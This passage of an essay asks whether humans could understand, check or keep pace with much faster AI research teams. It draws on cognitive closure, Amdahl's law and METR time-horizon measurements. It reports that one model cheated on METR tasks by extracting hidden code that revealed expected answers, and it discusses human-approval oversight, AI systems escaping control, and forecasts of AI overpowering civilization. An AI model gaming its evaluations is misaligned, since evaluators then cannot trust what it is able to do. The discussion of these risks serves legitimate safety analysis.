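The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks these comparisons with animals leave out language, which he considers the most important biological fact about us. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he argues that language joins human brains together, so that each of us benefits from the thinking others have done. He therefore considers comparing one human brain with one dolphin brain almost beside the point. He points out that we can all easily understand many ideas that were unthinkable even for the geniuses of our grandparents' generation.

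This is a good reason to doubt that our limits resemble an animal's. But all of Dennett's examples are ideas that some human eventually had, so they don't show that humans can reach every idea.

Dennett also has a more direct argument, which *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu 2016) quotes. A library of every possible book would have to include the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why we couldn't understand the whole book if we can understand every sentence in it.

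Each step of the 200-terabyte colouring proof is easy to check, but nobody understands the proof as a whole. A patient reader would have a much better chance of understanding a 500-page book, but even the best book of that length might not be good enough. An explanation of consciousness might need a million pages, or a word that no English sentence could adequately define.

Another philosopher, Uriah Kriegel, holds that understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers. If so, we can't infer our own limits from those of animals, because animals can't understand the questions in the first place. Demircioglu replies that some of the things animals fail to grasp have nothing to do with understanding questions, so the comparison still holds, though he claims only that it makes human closure plausible. Children also seem to be a problem for Kriegel's view, since a five-year-old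 can ask why the Moon doesn't fall down, and mean it, without being able to follow the answer for another ten years.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object to McGinn on different grounds in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They distinguish having a true theory from feeling that one grasps it. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as being in a combination of two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists use the equations to predict the behaviour of particles accurately. People once found it easy to grasp the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, which is false. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn has shown at most that a true theory of consciousness would never feel satisfying, and that scientists might still find one and use it.

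I find no such gap in the builder's case. With the right equations, he could work out how cold the room would get, even if the physics never felt natural to him.

If people can calculate with a theory, they can use it to test an AI's plans, even if nobody finds the theory intuitive.

### Could we notice a concept we lack?

People who believe that some concepts can't be taught to us can't give an example, because describing such a concept would require having it. McGinn adds in *Interrogative Closure* that there may be questions we can't ask because we lack the concepts to form them. This may seem to imply that we could never have evidence that such a concept exists.

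That goes too far, because people can notice the effects of something they have no concept of. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red card and a green card that look identical to him. He shuffles them behind his back, keeping track of which is which, and asks a friend to tell them apart. If the friend is right 20 times in a row, which would happen by luck about one time in a million, the man has excellent evidence that the cards differ in a way he can't see.

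An AI might similarly keep predicting which of two new materials will be stronger, and laboratory tests might keep confirming its predictions, although no scientist could say what it was responding to. If other AI systems learned the skill from its explanations but people never did, that would be some evidence of a concept humans can't acquire, but far from conclusive, because the explanations might be bad or the students might need more time. DeepMind's researchers taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's chess concepts, but their failure to teach others doesn't show that those were unteachable.

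*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* notes that culture and history may also restrict the concepts available to us. An outside observer could mistake such a restriction for a limit of the brain.

### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language with no words for exact numbers. In a study published in 2004, the psychologist Peter Gordon laid out small objects and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number. They were accurate with two or three objects. With more, their answers were roughly right on average, but the errors grew with the number of objects.

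Michael Frank and colleagues got a different result in 2008. The people they tested could match larger groups when they could see both rows, and made mistakes mainly when they had to remember a quantity, such as how many nuts had gone into a can. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then repeated the simplest matching task and again found errors above three. They suggested that Frank's participants had done better because Madora had earlier taught invented number words in their village. If that explanation is right, a few new words were enough to help people handle exact quantities better.

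Frank and colleagues later gave similar tasks to English speakers while they repeated a stream of speech, which kept them from counting in words. The English speakers made much the same kinds of mistakes as the Pirahã. Number words seem to be a tool for keeping an exact quantity in mind, and people who can't use them estimate instead.

The tool can be hard to teach. The linguist Daniel Everett, Caleb's father, reported that he and his family gave Pirahã adults evening lessons for eight months and that nobody learned to count to ten. He attributed this to their culture. There is no good reason to think their brains differ from those of people who can count, but someone who knew only about those lessons might have concluded that the Pirahã could never learn exact numbers.

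These studies show that a language can lack an important set of concepts and that its speakers can add to it. They don't show that people can extend a language to cover every possible concept, because the teachers already knew the numbers they were trying to teach.

### What fits in the mind at once

A limit on memory is easier to study than a concept nobody has. Working memory is the information a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. Estimates of its capacity vary, but many put it at about four items.

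In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many related factors people can consider together. They used charts of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, coffee might help people work at night but not in the morning, and this difference might depend on age. People did significantly worse with four factors than with three, and no better than chance with five, even though they had the charts in front of them.

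But paper can also help by letting people break a calculation into simple steps. If each of five factors has two possible values, there are 32 combinations, with one result for each. To calculate the five-way interaction, you subtract the results in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, and a child could do them all and get the right number without having any idea what it meant.

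People can also learn to pack more into each item. In an experiment around 1980, a student who practised for more than 200 hours increased the number of digits he could remember from about seven to 79. He was a keen runner and grouped many of the digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six. He had learned to form larger groups, but not to hold more of them at once. Scientific concepts similarly let an engineer think about "pressure" instead of trillions of molecules hitting a wall.

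This works only if there is a pattern to summarise. Suppose a drug helps or harms a patient depending on five yes-or-no facts about them. The five answers distinguish 32 kinds of patient, so there are 2^32, or about four billion, possible tables showing which kinds the drug helps. Some have a short description, such as "it helps if an odd number of the answers are yes". But in any fixed code, fewer than one table in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the 32-bit table itself. With 20 facts, the table would have over a million rows, and if it had no pattern, no teacher could explain it more briefly than by giving the whole table.

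A mind with a much larger working memory might take in such a table at a glance. People could still use the table by looking up the row for each patient. Finding new ideas piece by piece is probably harder, because someone who can see only a few pieces at once may never think to put the right ones together. Notes and diagrams therefore make up for much of our limited working memory when we check or use an idea, but for less of it when we try to find the idea or see it as a whole.

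### Trying a plan that nobody understands

The builder doesn't need to understand the air conditioner to find out whether it works. If someone gave him the machine and a supply of electricity, he could run it for an hour and feel that the room was cooler. People could check a machine this way even if it relied on a concept that no human could acquire.

However, a trial reveals only the effects that people think to look for and that happen while they are looking. Around 1930, chemists developed new cooling fluids called CFCs to replace poisonous or flammable ones. The chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it to show that CFCs were neither, and he was right. But in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. No trial in a single house would have revealed this, because the harm came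 from the total amount that people released over decades.

Other plans are too dangerous to try even once. Dennett notes that learning by trial and error works well as long as your early errors don't kill you. It is safer to test actions first in your imagination or in a computer simulation, but this requires a model that contains the relevant facts. The builder's idea of how houses work did not include the physics of compression, so he would have learned nothing useful by imagining the machine. If an AI's plan for altering the atmosphere relied on chemistry we didn't know, our simulations would also lack the facts needed to test it.

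People could ask the AI to teach them the missing facts and then test each one separately. The builder could try the fire piston, feel evaporating water cool his skin, and work towards the complete machine. Relying on his own experiments would also give him some protection against a dishonest inventor. But testing takes time, and it may miss a harmful effect that the inventor leaves out. It might not work at all for a plan that rests on a concept people can't be taught.

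Alternatively, people could refuse any plan that they can neither understand nor safely try, and ask for one that uses only familiar facts. For the builder, that would mean running river water past the walls, which cools a house less well but has only effects he could foresee. How much people would lose by following this rule depends on how many of the AI's best plans use facts or concepts they don't have. They would struggle to estimate that, because they couldn't tell which of the plans they rejected were good.

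## A research team that thinks a thousand times faster

Even if Deutsch and DragonGod are right that humans could eventually do anything a superintelligence could do, how reassuring that is depends on how long humans would take.

Suppose a research team consists of ten AI systems. Each is exactly as good as a leading human expert, with the same knowledge and blind spots, but thinks a thousand times faster. Unlike the sped-up dog, this team starts with all the abilities of human experts.

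The team gets through a year of work, nights and weekends included, in 8 hours and 46 minutes. A forty-year career takes about two weeks, and the ten years that DeepMind's definition allows the human experts take less than four days. But the team has to wait the equivalent of about six weeks for a chemical reaction that takes an hour, and almost three years for a human colleague who takes a day to answer an email.

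If the humans have a thousand times as long, the fast team is merely more efficient. Under a realistic time limit, it may be able to do things the humans cannot. In ten years, the fast team could finish thinking that would take ten human experts 10,000 years. However, humanity has far more than ten experts, and few projects consist only of thinking.

### Thinking is only part of most projects

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the other parts. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

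$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Take a ten-year project that consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. A team that thinks a thousand times faster does the thinking in just over three days but still has to wait a year, so it finishes the project only about ten times faster.

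| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up of the whole project | A ten-year project takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 9 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 91 times | 40 days |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 1 week |

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, thinking a thousand times faster would speed the project up by a factor of 9.9, and infinitely fast thought would raise that only to 10.

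So the same team would speed up some fields much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. They still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast team would run the project the way humans do, and it probably wouldn't. Human scientists often do a quick experiment because working out the answer in advance would take longer. If thinking takes almost no time, it makes sense to spend the equivalent of several years designing one experiment that answers five questions. Suppose a ten-year project is half thinking and half experiments. Faster thinking alone would cut it to about five years. If better planning also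 cut the experiments from five years to one, the project would take about one year.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) uses the Rubik's cube to show how abundant computation changes the method. Computers have shown that the cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers use around 50, because they rely on memorised routines and on intermediate goals such as finishing one side first. Their methods fit in a short booklet, while the shortest solutions fill a gigantic table. If every turn of the cube were a month-long experiment, using the table would save about two and a half years.

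Planning can't eliminate some delays. Finding out whether a treatment still works after five years takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. The table's figures are therefore a minimum for a team with the same laboratories as its human rivals, and nobody knows how far above that minimum such a team could get.

### Why more people cannot replace speed

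Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits. People have limited time, because each person has less than a million hours in which to learn. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. And they have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

The first two limits would matter much less without the third. If people could copy what they had learned to each other, a successor could continue exactly where a dead colleague stopped, and a thousand people could each solve part of a problem and merge the results. Instead, people have to pass on knowledge through speech, teaching, books and institutions, which work well but slowly. AI systems can copy what one has learned directly to another. They can also learn from far more material than a person could in a lifetime. Griffiths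 calculates that a person would need over 5,000 years to speak all the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each of which takes a day. If the steps are independent, like translating 1,000 separate documents, a thousand people can finish in a day. If each step needs the result of the one before, like repairing a machine in which every repair reveals the next fault, a thousand people will take about as long as one person, nearly three years. Running three shifts around the clock would at best triple the pace, while the fast team would finish in a day.

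On work that people can divide up, ten researchers at a thousand times normal speed would do only about as much as 10,000 ordinary researchers. The world has several million, so humanity would easily outdo the team. But if each step depends on the one before, no number of ordinary researchers could keep up with the team. Most research is a mixture of the two. Many groups can try different approaches to a disease at once, but the second generation of experiments has to wait for the results of the first.

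AI systems can have the advantage in both speed and numbers. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, expects that an AI will eventually be able to do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each running at 100 times human speed. Existing systems gain more from numbers than from speed. Each of the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 1,900 words a minute, roughly 13 times as many as a mathematician might think in that time. The rest of their advantage came from there being 10,000 of them.

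### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how much human work an AI can do without help. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then measures how often the AI succeeds at tasks of that length. The length at which the AI succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the AI several attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a human needs and h is the AI's time horizon, the curve has the form

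$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When a task's length t equals the 50% horizon h, the AI has a one-half chance of success. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is 12 hours, the AI will succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), saying it was much too cautious.

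The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long and has to estimate how long people would need for many of them, so choices in the analysis matter more than they used to. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

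Cheating has also become a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update published in November with new tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

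A time horizon is not a measure of speed. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for 12 hours, or that it does 12 hours' work in a minute. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, which is a real advantage but far less than a thousandfold one.

A time horizon also can't show whether an AI can do things that humans can't do at all. METR usually bases a task's length on how long people took to do it, and otherwise estimates how long they would take. A task that no human could ever do would have no length, so it couldn't go on the chart. Two AI systems that can both do everything on METR's list would get the same score, even if one could also do a thousand useful things that are impossible for humans. A horizon of a hundred years would show only that an AI could do what a person could do in a hundred years. The unsolved Erdős problems are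 a better test in this respect, although solving one wouldn't show that humans never could.

### Speed in real projects

Developers using AI ported Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. If the project would have taken programmers a year without AI, then AI made it about 33 times faster.

Programmers could have done this port without AI, so it is a good example of an efficiency gap. It also suited AI unusually well, because much of the work of porting a program can be done in parallel and the old version shows what the new one should do. Deciding what a new program should do would have been harder to speed up.

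Everyday research at AI companies is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of only about 16 minutes, and Google's about nine. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview manages tasks of about four hours at the same success rate.

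Part of the difference arises because the people METR timed were new to each task and took longer than someone who knew the project would. But Naam thinks benchmarks also leave out most of what makes real work difficult. His figures depend on adjustments for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, though he says the adjustments don't change his conclusions much.

The most direct evidence about research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at about 1.3 to 3 times.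 Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Amdahl's law predicts a twofold speed-up if half the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. The other half might be nearly as easy to automate, or it might consist of waiting for computers to finish training runs. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report they would use to estimate how much more speed to expect.

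### Being too slow in a contest

Several people who replied to DragonGod thought the question made little difference to the danger from AI. They argued that a system powerful enough to destroy humanity would be just as dangerous if its advantage were only quantitative. One of them left open whether an AI could have a thought that no human would ever understand, because the answer didn't affect the risk.

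This argument is strongest when there is an opponent. Suppose the fast team wants to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital needs a week to test and install a repair once it learns of a security flaw. That gives the attackers the equivalent of 19 years to exploit the flaw and look for the next one. The hospital's engineers may be just as clever and able to find every flaw given time, but in practice they can't protect the hospital because the attack comes before the repair.

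History also shows that people with the same kind of brain can be very unequal in a war. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. The Sudanese could have learned to make machine guns, but not in time for the battle. A fifty-year lead in technology was enough to decide it, and the fast team could do fifty years of thinking in 18 days.

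MacAskill and Moorhouse consider human decisions as well as battles. They ask what would have happened if the technological changes from 1925 to 2025 had taken ten years instead of a hundred, and everything else had sped up by the same factor. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

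If technology speeds up and people don't, it's as if people had slowed down. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same comparison, people facing a rival a thousand times faster would be awake for about a minute a day.

They expect this because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. Once the two totals are similar, continued growth in AI would quickly multiply the world's research effort. The argument doesn't assume that AI will use concepts humans can't learn, and it would hold even if every AI researcher were only as good as a human one.

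Cotra goes further and expects that, if AI systems speed up their own development, the resulting systems will be able to develop new weapons very quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict" (quoted by Mother Jones). Her forecast covers better systems as well as faster ones, so we can learn little from it about what speed alone could do.

The examples also assume that the fast party can act as quickly as it thinks. Breaking into a computer takes little besides thinking. But the British needed mines, factories, ships and a railway across the desert before they could fire a machine gun at Omdurman. If the fast team designed a new weapon in three days, it would still have to build a factory, which humans could notice.

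### What a thousandfold better measurement buys

Some things are hard to predict however fast you think. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so two nearly identical situations soon become completely different. Heninger argues that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could know.

If the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, after t days it is

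$$e(t) = e_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

If an initial error e₀ doubles every T days, the forecast is useful until the error reaches some size L, after T × log₂(L/e₀) days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate divides e₀ by 1,000 and adds T × log₂(1,000) days, or about ten doubling times. Adding ten more would require a measurement a million times more accurate than the original. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, a thousandfold improvement would add about 20 days. Real forecasts would gain less, because small errors, such as those in the position of a single thunderstorm, grow much faster than large ones.

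Pinball shows how quickly prediction becomes hopeless. If each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by five, an initial uncertainty the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, nearly the width of the ball. Measuring the initial position a thousand times more accurately would let you predict only about four more bounces.

Thinking faster doesn't supply the better measurement either. A team that analysed yesterday's weather data for the equivalent of a thousand years would still lack the readings that nobody took. All that extra effort would improve its results only modestly, just as a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no choices in an exhaustive search.

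In a 2022 essay on AI risk, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that wars, markets and politics are so unpredictable that planning further ahead soon stops helping. Successful political and business leaders are usually cleverer than average but seldom the cleverest people around. An AI that could plan twenty steps ahead in world politics would gain little, because something unforeseen would usually upset the plan by the third step. AI systems would be much better than people at shorter tasks, such as writing code, but humans could use AI tools for those tasks without giving the tools long-term goals of their own.

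This argument is flawed because controlling a system doesn't require predicting it. A person balancing a broomstick on one hand doesn't know which way it will lean in a minute, but keeps it upright by constantly making small corrections. Speed is a huge advantage here because it gives errors less time to grow. If an error doubles every minute, someone who takes ten minutes to respond lets it grow about a thousandfold, while someone who responds a thousand times faster, in 0.6 seconds, lets it grow by less than 1%. In an unpredictable crisis, the fast team wouldn't need to plan twenty moves ahead if it could react after every move while the humans were still deciding what to do.

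Chaos also limits both sides. If neither can forecast next month's weather, forecasting it can't give either an advantage, and the contest depends more on other factors, such as reaction speed. Barak and Edelman have an answer on reaction speed, because reacting quickly is the kind of short-term task for which humans could use AI tools.

### Human tools and human rules

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also emphasise tools in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI shouldn't be compared with human brains alone, since humans owe nearly all their power over the world to technology. They expect AI to change society over decades, because companies and governments have to change how they work before a new invention is much use, and because people are careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also predict that AI won't forecast political events such as elections much better than trained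 people using simple software.

Chess players who had more rooks than Leela still lost to it because they had to choose every move themselves. If the rules had let them use a chess program, they could have drawn. People who expect tools to protect us from a superintelligence assume that we could use such tools in a real contest with one.

But the comparison may exclude such a tool. If humans need AI systems that are as fast as their opponent, then humans with ordinary tools can't keep up. Using those systems may still be a sound plan for staying safe, provided they are reliable. Aaronson makes a related point in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker, a psychologist, compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which people can imagine but will almost certainly never encounter. Aaronson replies that we can regard aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because there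 is still so much that we can do and they can't. If a device did everything important better than we could, it is unclear what the people using it would contribute.

Requiring human approval would slow an AI down. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps that each take an AI one second. Working alone, the AI finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, it takes more than eight and a half hours. A company or an army that insists on human approval would often lose to a rival that doesn't, so competition would push both to drop the requirement.

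Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can keep control without approving every step, by setting limits in advance. For example, American stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices fall by a certain amount in a day, which gives people time to think even though trading programs are far faster than they are. Similarly, an engineer can give a program access to one database instead of a whole network.

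Rules can also make the faster party wait, which is what slower chess players would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of an institution that could fall behind. It has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held its meeting about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results. They treat the delay as harmful, and during a pandemic it was, but the same delay would force an AI company with a thousand new drugs to let people examine them first. Such rules work only on those who obey them, so they would do little to stop a thief, an enemy state or an AI system that had escaped its owners' control.

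### Facts that would decide the dispute

Both sides could accept Amdahl's law and still disagree about how much a faster mind would speed up the most dangerous projects. Researchers could find out by timing the steps of past projects, and they might find that each side is right about some dangers. If stealing money through computer networks is 99.9% thinking and typing, a faster mind would be dangerous there almost immediately. If developing a new biological weapon is mostly growing cultures and repeating failed experiments, thinking a thousand times faster may save only half the time, and equipment suppliers would have months to notice something odd.

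It would also help to know how many experiments good planning can replace. A company could give similar problems to laboratories with and without AI planners and count the experiments each needed to reach the same result. If the AI-planned laboratories needed a tenth as many, Amdahl's table would badly underestimate how much faster thinking can speed up research. If they needed nearly as many, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong case that the physical world limits how fast research can go.

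The speed of research at AI companies is another test, and it is already under way. If people or training runs still account for a tenth of the work, and AI can't reduce that tenth, progress can never become more than ten times faster, however good AI gets at the rest. The speedup would grow for a while and then level off. If it passes ten times with no sign of slowing, the bottleneck explanation is wrong. METR could probably judge this sooner if it were free to publish what it learned about bottlenecks.

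In contests, what matters is how quickly defenders respond compared with how quickly attackers strike. Hospitals and power companies could measure how long they now take to repair a known flaw, and how much of that time they spend thinking, testing or waiting for someone's signature. Faster software can shorten the thinking and testing, but the wait for a signature will stay the same unless the organization decides in advance which repairs can go ahead without one.
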